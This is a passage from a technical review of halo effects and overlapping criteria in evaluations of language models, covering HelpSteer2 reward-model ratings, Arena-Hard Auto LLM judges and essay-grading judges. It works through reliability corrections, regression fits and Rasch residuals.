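Each annotator rated a response on all five attributes. At least three people rated every response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team then kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most closely. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. These steps removed about half of the annotations.

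Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa rose from .465 in the first round to .791 in the final data for helpfulness, and from .472 to .793 for correctness. Clearer instructions explain some of the rise, but discarding disagreeing ratings will raise agreement in any dataset. It can also preserve mistakes, because if three of five annotators believe a confident but false answer, the filter may well keep their ratings and drop those of the two who caught the error.

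### One network, five scores

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on top of two language models, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B. The linear layer at the top has five outputs, called heads, instead of one. Each head scores one attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between each head's score and the human rating. Unlike in a Bradley-Terry model, a score of 3.1 therefore means that human raters should give the response about 3.1 out of 4.

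Squared error is smallest when the output equals the average rating that annotators would give such a response, so the correctness head learns to predict what annotators call correct, including their mistakes. The loss has no term that encourages the five outputs to differ. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity output helps the network distinguish wordiness from quality, which is plausible because annotators rated verbosity almost independently of helpfulness. The annotators' ratings provide far less information for distinguishing correctness from helpfulness.

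To train other models, the team combined three of the outputs into one reward:

$$.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + .80 \times \text{correctness} + .45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

The .80 weight on correctness is only weak evidence that this reward favours correctness over helpfulness, because when two scores are nearly identical, moving weight from one to the other has little effect on the total. In a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model was slightly more accurate on the RewardBench benchmark (93.0% against 92.4%), even though the team had used RewardBench to tune the weights on the other model's five outputs.

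### A correlation above 1

The table shows how each attribute correlates with helpfulness. The last two columns are rough estimates, explained below.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Weighted kappa | Estimated reliability of three raters | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .943 | .793 | .92 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | .498 | .428 | .69 | .62 |
| Complexity | .181 | .427 | .69 | .23 |
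| Verbosity | .060 | .548 | .78 | .07 |

Kappa compares single annotators, but the released ratings average three of them, which cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If kappa stands in for single-rater reliability, helpfulness gets 3 × .791 / (1 + 2 × .791) = .92, and correctness also gets .92. The correction for attenuation then gives

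$$\frac{.943}{\sqrt{.92 \times .92}} = 1.03.$$

No true correlation can exceed 1, so at least one assumption is wrong. The most likely one is that the errors are independent, because the same person gave both ratings and one mistake can affect both.

This calculation is rough. Kappa measures agreement and only approximates reliability. Spearman–Brown assumes interchangeable raters, whereas NVIDIA selected these three because they agreed. That selection makes the reliabilities look too high, and lower reliabilities would increase the overshoot of .03. The overshoot would mean little if the reliabilities could easily be higher than assumed. A single annotator would need a reliability of about .85 to bring the result down to 1.

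Newer estimates support the same conclusion. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimate the reliability of a single helpfulness rating at .48 using all the raters, .62 comparing one annotator with the others, and .78 using only the three NVIDIA kept. The first two figures imply reliabilities of .73 and .83 for an average of three ratings. If correctness is about as reliable as helpfulness, as the kappas suggest, the corrected correlation becomes 1.29 or 1.14. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that their figures describe the raters and not exactly the released ratings, which are rounded averages of the three closest scores.

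It would be easy to conclude that shared errors produced the .943. They can't have produced most of it. Suppose both averages have reliability $R$, the stable parts of the two ratings correlate at $\rho$, and the errors correlate at $c$. Then

$$.943 = R\rho + (1-R)c.$$

At the lowest reliability, .73, the stable parts must correlate at least (.943 − .27)/.73 = .92, even if the errors are perfectly correlated ($c = 1$). At a reliability of .92, the minimum is .94. Individual annotators' errors explain why the correction overshoots, but the two attributes would be nearly inseparable even without those errors. Similarly, the criteria in the SummEval experts' ratings overlapped almost as much between experts as within one. However, the "stable part" is whatever annotators have in common, including any mistake that most of them make.

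### Why low correlations are weak evidence of separation

Among the other attributes, coherence correlates with helpfulness at only .498, but this doesn't clearly show that annotators could tell the two apart, because the coherence ratings vary little. They bunch near the top of the scale, as the fluency ratings did in SummEval, with an average of 3.64 out of 4 and a standard deviation of .65, about half that of helpfulness (1.27). Correcting for noise raises the correlation to .62 but doesn't correct for the narrow range.

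Coherence varied more in the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), where one annotator rated each response. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at .635 before any correction, but it added almost nothing to what correctness already predicted. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at .8525, so it alone accounted for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, while all four attributes together accounted for 73.0%.

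Complexity and verbosity are a poor test of halo for a different reason. A high score on either is no better or worse than a low one, so an annotator who loved a response would have no reason to rate it as more or less verbose. The low correlations do rule out the crudest carelessness, such as giving a response the same score on all five attributes.

### Three readings of .943

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that correctness really does determine helpfulness. They suggest that factual accuracy matters more for overall quality once nearly all responses are coherent, which would explain why the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from .853 in HelpSteer to .943 in HelpSteer2. This is reasonable for prompts that ask for information, since a wrong answer to a factual question is rarely much use. However, HelpSteer2 also averages the ratings of several people, and its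 helpfulness ratings are more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.27 against .98). Both changes would tend to raise the correlation even if accuracy mattered no more than before.

The definitions also overlap. The full name of the correctness scale is "Correctness/Completeness", and its lowest rating covers responses that are "completely irrelevant to the prompt". An annotator who follows the instructions perfectly will therefore give a true but irrelevant answer a low correctness rating. The guidelines describe helpfulness as the overall quality rating. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a yes or no, and the response gives the right answer in a full sentence. It gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness, so the two ratings can differ, though only by one point in this case.

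The remaining reading is halo: annotators may rate a response they like as correct without checking every claim.

A training experiment with the original HelpSteer is only weak evidence that the labels carry separate information. Wang and colleagues trained language models to produce responses with requested ratings, leaving out one attribute at a time. Without the helpfulness ratings, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of choosing true answers over false ones, rose from .561 to .575. They took this to suggest that optimising for helpfulness can make responses somewhat less correct. But leaving out correctness lowered the score only to .547, while leaving out verbosity lowered it to .522. If the labels measured what their names suggest, leaving out correctness should have lowered the score most.

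### What annotators said they attended to

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators also chose between the two responses to each prompt and explained their choice in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations. It classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, came up in 5.9%, agreement with the user or imitation of the user's writing style in 1.4%, and an authoritative or assertive tone in 0.3%.

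Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. The explanations show which reasons annotators considered worth giving, but the annotators had just rated the same responses on the five attributes, and their instructions put following the prompt first and correctness second. More importantly, an annotator misled by a confident tone writes that the response was more accurate, and that explanation counts towards correctness.

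### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for this kind of mistake. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and a baseline had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves, because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes.

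The table shows the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most by the researchers' count. The researchers seem to have checked only about 50 to 60 responses per tone, and they knew what they were looking for, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, under any plausible correction, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive responses.

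Assertiveness ratings from one group of annotators also correlated at .68 with overall quality ratings from another. If a confident tone makes a response seem both better and more accurate, then helpfulness and correctness will correlate even when different people rate them. Annotators share this mistake, so it would be in the stable part of the HelpSteer2 ratings, and filtering for agreement would not remove it. HelpSteer2's more detailed guidelines and at least two human reviews of its annotators' work may have made the effect smaller, but nobody has repeated the tone experiment with those annotators.

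Hosking and colleagues also found something closer to an ordinary halo effect. They sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant but should be no less factual than any other. The instructions were explicit that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality, so there was none of the overlap in definitions that complicates HelpSteer2. Annotators still marked these responses as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves.

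### Ratings that would separate the explanations

The cheapest improvement would be to have different people rate each attribute. If one panel rated only correctness and another only helpfulness, one person's mistake could no longer affect both scores, and the correction for attenuation would be more reliable. Hosking and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small scale, collecting overall quality ratings both from the people who had marked errors and from people who had not. In almost every case, the errors correlated more strongly with quality when the same person had judged both. They attribute this to priming, since looking for particular errors makes an annotator give them more weight. Separate panels would remove this priming too.

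Separate panels can't detect a bias that all the raters share, or show whether the attributes simply occur together in these responses. For that, researchers need responses that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but partly incorrect. Asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, a model might accurately describe how carpets are made, which is correct but useless. Another response might give instructions that work but a false explanation of why they work. This test would need a narrower definition of correctness, with completeness rated separately. Researchers could start from HelpSteer2's guidelines, which already include separate checkboxes for incorrect and missing information.

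If annotators then rated the carpet history as correct and marked down the false explanation, the .943 would mostly reflect HelpSteer2's prompts and its broad definition of correctness. If their correctness ratings still followed usefulness, a halo effect would be the better explanation. The five-output reward model could score the same responses, to test whether its correctness score follows factual accuracy or usefulness. Both tests would require checking the facts independently, because the annotators' correctness ratings are themselves in question.

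## Arena-Hard Auto: five criteria that behave like one

A prompted judge doesn't need training on ratings like HelpSteer2's, and its instructions can define each criterion and forbid mixing them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work on Arena-Hard Auto, a popular chat benchmark. Most of the five criteria they studied correlated above .93 with one another. Yet in a regression for one judge, the five scores together explained only about a tenth of the variation in its overall verdicts. The correlations most likely describe averages for whole models, while the regression describes single judgments, which would explain how both results can hold.

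### The benchmark and the added criteria

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, originally GPT-4-0314, and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. It judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgments. A Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies most reward models, turns these judgments into a ranking, often called an Elo ranking. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings.

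The original benchmark collects only the overall verdict. The criterion scores come from a modified prompt that some of the same researchers introduced earlier in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). In a single response, the judge compares the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much each criterion should count for the task, and gives an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used four judges, all since superseded: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

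The prompt includes an instruction not to mix criteria, but its definitions of them overlap. Correctness includes following any instructions about style and formatting. The definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher. Even a judge that followed this prompt perfectly would therefore produce somewhat correlated scores.

### Schematic adherence

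Feuer and colleagues call their first measure schematic adherence. It is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that a regression on its criterion scores can explain. Let $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{i5}$ be the five criterion scores in judgment $i$, and $o_i$ the overall verdict, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The linear version is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

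Each $\beta_j$ is the weight of one criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. The fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. A polynomial version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, in case, say, an error matters more in an unsafe answer. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values.

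| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .703 | .738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .518 | .554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | .459 | .481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | .369–.376 | .394–.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | .260 | .292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | .068–.101 | .095–.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The polynomial terms add at most .04, so simple interactions between criteria do not account for much of the gap.

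Missing data explains only a little of DeepSeek's low $R^2$. When the software could not extract a criterion score from the judge's response, it recorded a tie. These ties made up 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in two of the settings without reasoning. If a tie is close to the average score, replacing 15% of the scores with ties multiplies $R^2$ by about .85. That would lower GPT-4o-mini's $R^2$ from .74 to .63, still far above DeepSeek's .10.

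### Psychometric validity

The other measure, psychometric validity, combines three statistics. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the test-takers. Here the test-takers are models and the items are the benchmark's questions. For criterion $i$ and $n$ questions,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(X_{ij})}{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_j X_{ij}\right)}\right),$$

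where $X_{ij}$ is a model's score on criterion $i$ for question $j$. If models that do well on one question also do well on others, their totals spread out far more than the separate questions would suggest, and alpha approaches 1.

Alpha was at least .9 for most criteria and judges, but a high alpha is easy to reach with 500 questions. When the questions have equal variances, alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula with questions in place of raters, so an average correlation of just .018 between questions is enough for an alpha of .90.

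The cross-loading ratio comes from a factor analysis. It divides a criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other:

$$\mathrm{CLR}_i = \frac{\lambda_{ii}}{\max_{j \neq i}|\lambda_{ij}|}.$$

A ratio of 2 means that a criterion follows its own factor twice as closely as any other factor, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. In Feuer and colleagues' data, the loadings overlapped extensively for all four judges.

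The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\,\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}.$$

The numerator is the average absolute correlation between questions scored on different criteria. The denominator contains the same average for questions scored on one criterion. If the averages are .36 between correctness and style and .40 within each, the ratio is .36/.40 = .90. Researchers conventionally regard anything above .85 as too much overlap. Like the correction for attenuation, the ratio accounts for noisy scores correlating weakly with everything.

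However, taking absolute values is a problem in small samples. Across a dozen models, two unrelated sets of scores have an average absolute correlation of about .25 by chance. If scores on single questions were pure noise, the numerator and denominator would both be about .25, and the ratio would be about 1. A high HTMT could therefore mean that the judge's criteria overlap or that its scores on single questions are very noisy.

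Feuer and colleagues average the three statistics into one index, after rescaling the cross-loading ratio to run from 0 to 1:

$$R_{\text{psychometric}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar{\alpha} + \overline{\mathrm{CLR}}_{\text{norm}} + 1 - \overline{\mathrm{HTMT}}\right).$$

The paper's appendix gives a different version of the total that also penalises missing scores. Under that version, a judge with a very high alpha and five completely interchangeable criteria would still get .50 out of 1. The separate statistics are more informative than either total.

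Even a perfectly repeatable judge can fail to separate the criteria, so a low index does not imply that repeated runs of the benchmark could give noticeably different scores, though they also interpret it that way.

### Why the criteria can agree and still not explain the verdict

The regressions for the four judges use single judgments. The correlations above .93 are rank correlations for one set of models, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they ranked single judgments or models. They much more likely ranked models, because they describe the result as consistent with earlier work, and their own earlier paper correlated scores across models.

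As with the SummEval systems, averaging raises the correlations between criteria, and here the effect could be very large. Suppose that 10% of the variation in each score comes from how good the model is in general, and the other 90% is specific to one answer and one criterion. The overall verdict has the same make-up. The table shows what follows if each model answers 500 prompts (invented numbers):

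| | Single judgments | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two criteria | .10 | .98 |
| Variance in the verdict explained by five criteria | 4% | 98% |

Averaging over 500 prompts shrinks the answer-specific part from .90 to .90/500 = .0018 and leaves the model part at .10, so the correlation becomes .10/.1018 = .98. The judge in this example still separates the criteria perfectly, because among one model's answers, the style score doesn't predict the correctness score. The averages correlate only because better models score higher on every criterion.

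The real models behind the correlations varied widely in ability, from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to GPT-4. Even a perfect judge would put OPT-125M at or near the bottom for correctness, completeness and style. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 12 models. An approximate 95% interval around a single correlation of .93 runs from .76 to .98.

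*Style Outweighs Substance* contains some evidence that the criteria do not always behave as one. Across models, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (.999) and strongly with completeness (.96) and correctness (.88). But its correlation with conciseness was only .11, so the judges did not simply give better models higher scores on every criterion.

High correlations between criteria would not guarantee a high $R^2$ even in single judgments, because criteria can agree closely with one another yet predict the outcome poorly. A correlation of .93 between correctness and style within single answers would still be strong evidence that the judge could not tell them apart, but the published figures do not establish that correlation.

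The judge also gives all six scores in one response, so earlier scores may influence later ones. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria in separate calls, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. One would expect this if differences between models dominate the averages.

### What the ranking hides

When Feuer and colleagues regressed the final Elo-style rankings, rather than single verdicts, on the criteria, $R^2$ rose to .998 for the linear version and 1.000 for the polynomial one. They conclude that converting verdicts to a ranking hides the judge's inconsistency.

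The 1.000 is uninformative because the polynomial version has 21 coefficients and each set contains only 10 to 12 models. With one data point per model, a formula with that many coefficients can fit any ranking perfectly. The .998 is harder to dismiss because the linear version has only six coefficients, but the invented example reached 98% through averaging alone, with no Elo-style conversion.

The conversion itself does very little. Because the judge compares every model with the same baseline, the Bradley-Terry score of model $i$ depends only on its own share of wins against that baseline, $w_i$:

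$$s_i = s_{\text{baseline}} + \ln\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}.$$

A higher share of wins always gives a higher score, so both rank the models in the same order. (Arena-Hard Auto counts a strong preference as three wins.) Feuer and colleagues also object that the method forces preferences to be transitive. That is a fair criticism of Elo rankings in general, but this benchmark's data could not contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the judge never compares A with B directly.

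A single ranking conceals how unstable individual verdicts are. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same two models' answers to 500 prompts from a later version of the benchmark, at temperature 0. Repeating the identical run moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100, but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Small changes in score still affected the tested model's rank among 28 models, which was 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs, because its neighbours had similar scores.

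Yorke also replaced the benchmark's usual criteria with instructions to put accuracy first. The overall score changed by half a point, which is within the margin of error, but the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 percentage points more than repetition alone would explain. Those 6.7 points matter more for a reward signal than the change in the overall score, because a reward signal depends on verdicts about individual answers. A developer who looked only at the overall score might conclude that the criteria made no difference.

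### Does a low fit show that the judge ignores its criteria?

Feuer and colleagues interpret unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may be. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the five criteria, so a verdict based on something else, such as formatting, would be a real failure. But the regression could also fit badly for less worrying reasons.

One reason is that the prompt requires the judge to choose different weights for different tasks, while the regression assumes that the weights never change. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the prompts and entirely on style for the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and equally variable. The best fixed weights are .5 and .5, and they explain only half of the variance, even though the judge has followed its instructions exactly. The appendix to *When Judgment Becomes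 Noise* defines a version of the regression with separate weights for each cluster of similar questions. If that version fitted much better, changing weights would be a good explanation.

This defence works only if single answers score differently on different criteria. If correctness and style always received nearly the same score, it would hardly matter which the judge used. So Feuer and colleagues' two criticisms partly undercut each other. As the criteria become more interchangeable in single judgments, changing weights can explain less of the poor fit, which then counts more against the judge.

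The unexplained variance could also be noise. In Yorke's repeated runs, verdicts agreed with a weighted kappa of .763. If that is roughly the reliability of a verdict, criterion scores from a separate run could explain little more than 76% of the variance, and GPT-4o-mini's 74% would be close to the maximum. The limit isn't strict, because scores from the same response can share some of the noise. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for DeepSeek's 10%, since its verdicts would have to be almost random. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report test–retest reliabilities above .95 in a study of 21 judges. Running DeepSeek-R1-32B twice on the same answers would show how much of its unexplained variance is noise.

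### What alpha describes

Zhu's objection to KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, also applies to the alphas here. With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges or prompts, so the formula has no term for the judge. It divides the variation among responses, items and a remainder, and the judge's mistakes are mixed into all three.

Some judging errors can raise the coefficient. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's errors clustered, so some answers received several undeserved points and others none. When Zhu instead scattered errors at the same rates randomly over the correct labels, KR-20 fell from .52 to an average of .47. The clustered errors raised KR-20 because they made some answers look consistently better than they were. Similarly, a judge on Arena-Hard Auto that always overrated one model's style would increase the spread between models and could raise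 alpha.

Zhu's direct discussion of *When Judgment Becomes Noise* is fairly mild. All four judges scored the same benchmark, so the choice of questions does not explain the differences between their alphas. The judge with the highest alpha still need not be the most accurate. The objection applies more strongly to the level of alpha, which will be high for almost any competent judge when the models being judged range from OPT-125M to GPT-4.

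Zhu recommends also calculating the coefficient from correct labels, to show what a perfect judge would get on the same responses. This is practical for a checklist of facts, but nobody has correct labels for style. For style, researchers can vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording.

### Judges that agree on the attributes but not on the winner

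Criteria could also fit the verdict poorly because of how judges weigh attributes, even if they recognise them well. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *JudgeProfile* with 21 judges and 50,013 response pairs. Each judge chose an overall winner and separately assessed which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy.

Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and any comparison on which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Excluding these uncertain cases probably raises agreement. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better, but all of them found plan B more specific.

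Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges agreed on every attribute that both had assessed consistently, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The judges probably weigh the attributes differently. In a regression similar to Feuer and colleagues', each judge's weights were nearly the same in two halves of the data (reliabilities of .91 to .99), but the weights of different judges correlated at only .61 on average.

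This is evidence against a simple halo effect. If judges rated their preferred response higher on every attribute, judges that prefer different responses should disagree about most attributes. But many of the 87 attributes, such as humor or verbosity, are not clearly good or bad, so preferring a response would be unlikely to raise its scores on them, as with verbosity in HelpSteer2.

Agreement was much lower on attributes that are clearly desirable. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges may have chosen different winners because they disagreed about the facts, or each may have considered its preferred response more accurate because it preferred it. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in style could distinguish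 these explanations by showing whether judges still rate the response they prefer as more accurate.

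## Essay grading: is the judge's halo worse than a human's?

The near-identical criteria in Arena-Hard Auto don't show whether human raters would have kept them apart any better. Essay grading is a good way to test this because trained raters routinely score essays on several criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, August 2026) compared halo in 12 language-model judges with halo in human raters. The planned comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as the humans, but the humans had more when both scored the same essays on the same criteria. That result doesn't settle the question, because the measure of halo depends heavily on which other raters are in the analysis.

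### The essays and the judges

The main set is 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Evaluators on public correction websites scored each essay on five competencies, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Another 1,400 essays, in English, come from ASAP, a dataset released for a 2012 competition. Two trained raters independently scored each one.

The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each judge scored every essay three times, without writing any reasoning first. On the ENEM essays, each judge gave all five competency scores in one response. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, so only 11 judges scored the English essays.

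Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but the only record of that timing is in the author's own files. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and no other team has repeated the study. But the scores, raw responses and code are public, so others can check the calculations.

### Why raw correlations cannot measure halo

Students who organise an argument well often have good grammar too, so some of the correlation between their essay scores reflects real ability, which is called true halo. Some comes from the rater, and *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) calls this illusory halo. Correlations between scores for different ENEM competencies averaged .48 to .79, depending on the judge, and .64 for human scores, but these figures include both kinds of halo.

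Checking each criterion against human scores doesn't solve the problem either. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, with reference scores from 12 consistent raters. GPT-4.1's scores for language complexity correlated at .85 with the reference scores for complexity, but the scores it gave when asked only for an overall score correlated with them at .93. For willingness to communicate, the correlation rose from .34 to .91. A judge that ignored the criterion and graded overall quality would have seemed better at judging both traits.

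This is possible because the reference scores for overall proficiency correlated at .98 or .99 with complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. Some of that correlation may be halo in the human ratings, since the raters gave each essay an overall score before scoring the separate traits.

Bannò and colleagues therefore compared each trait's score with the essay's average across all traits, to test whether a rater could find an essay's particular weaknesses. On a measure that favours precision, where guessing would score about 12, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 and a single human rater scored 31.4. The human did slightly better at finding particular strengths (34.6 against 32.0). GPT-4.1's scores carried about as much information about individual traits as one person's did. Both raters' results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each rater on the same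 140 essays they used for the test.

### What the Rasch model removes

Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exam raters. It predicts the score each judge should give each essay on each criterion. Halo is the part of a judge's deviations from those predictions that is shared across criteria.

For essay $n$, judge $j$, criterion $d$ and repetition $r$, the model sets the odds of a score $k$ against the next lower score:

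$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge, and $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion. The term $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repetitions, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from score $k-1$ to $k$.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 2, with $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = .5$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ both zero, and thresholds $\tau_1 = -1$ and $\tau_2 = 1$. The log-odds are 1.5 for a score of 1 rather than 0, and −.5 for a score of 2 rather than 1. This gives probabilities of .12, .55 and .33 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and an expected score of 1.21. If the judge gives a 2, the residual is .79. Dividing it by the model's predicted standard deviation (.64) gives a standardised residual of about 1.2.

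Each ENEM essay has five such residuals per judge, one for each competency. Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for every pair of competencies across essays and averaged the ten correlations. The average should be near zero if a surprisingly high score on one competency doesn't predict surprisingly high scores on the others. A larger positive average means a stronger halo.

The model gives each essay only one level of quality, so things other than halo can also produce a positive average. Two competencies may be more closely related to each other than to the rest. A judge may also be right to rate an essay higher than the other raters do, which would make all five residuals high.

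### The planned comparison and its reversal

On the ENEM essays, residual halo averaged .26 across the 12 judges and ranged from .15 to .49. The planned human baseline came from two sets of ASAP essays on which raters had scored separate traits. Residual halo was .00 to .07 for the set 7 raters and .26 for the set 8 raters, with a pooled value of .148. The judges' average exceeded the pooled value by .116, just over the .10 margin Sunkavalli had fixed in advance.

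The two sides of this comparison differed in language, criteria and essays as well as in the kind of rater. After an independent reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had the 11 remaining judges score the traits on sets 7 and 8 and fitted one Rasch model per set to judges and humans together:

| | Judges' median | Judges' range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
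| ASAP set 8 | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two humans, and the other nine judges were below both.

Sunkavalli considers these the better estimates but the question unresolved. The check was not pre-registered, and it followed a result unfavourable to the judges. Sunkavalli acknowledges that a favourable result might not have prompted the same scrutiny.

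### Why the same raters' halo changed

The human raters' residual halo on sets 7 and 8 was .00 to .26 when the model included only humans and .36 to .59 when it also included the judges, even though the human scores were the same in both analyses. The halo estimate therefore depended heavily on the calibration, meaning which raters were used to fit the model.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a rater's score on each criterion is the essay's true quality, plus the rater's personal overall opinion of the essay, plus an error specific to that criterion. The personal opinions have variance $B$ and the specific errors variance $E$, all independent. If the analysis estimates an essay's quality by averaging the scores of $N$ raters on $D$ criteria, the average correlation between a rater's residuals is

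$$\frac{B\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)-\frac{E}{ND}}{B\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+E\left(1-\frac{1}{ND}\right)}.$$

With five criteria and $B = E$, the same rater gets these values:

| Raters in the calibration | Residual halo |
|---|---|
| 1 | −.25 |
| 2 | .29 |
| 13 | .48 |

With one rater, the rater's overall opinion becomes the estimate of quality, so none of it remains in the residuals. Adding raters moves the estimate away from any one rater's opinion, which leaves more of that opinion in the residuals, where it counts as halo.

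Another problem with the joint analysis is that it included 11 judges and only two humans. If the judges tend to like the same essays, the estimate of quality will mostly reflect their shared taste. Their residuals will then be smaller, while a human who disagrees with them will seem to have more halo. Suppose humans and judges all have $B = E$, as before, but half of the variance in the judges' personal opinions is shared by all 11. The calculation then gives .32 for the judges and .55 for the humans, although an overall opinion influences every rater equally. This gap is similar to the one Sunkavalli found.

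Automated judges appear to agree with one another more than with human raters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch had four automated judges score English learners' essays from the ELLIPSE dataset. The judges' average weighted kappa was .38 with one another and .18 with the human ratings. A fairer test of halo would include equal numbers of humans and judges, or estimate each essay's quality from a separate group of raters.

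A halo of .26 in one study and .40 in another therefore doesn't show that the second judge is worse, unless the texts, criteria and calibration match. Psychologists had similar doubts long before language models. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) recommended a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, partly because they confound true and illusory halo.

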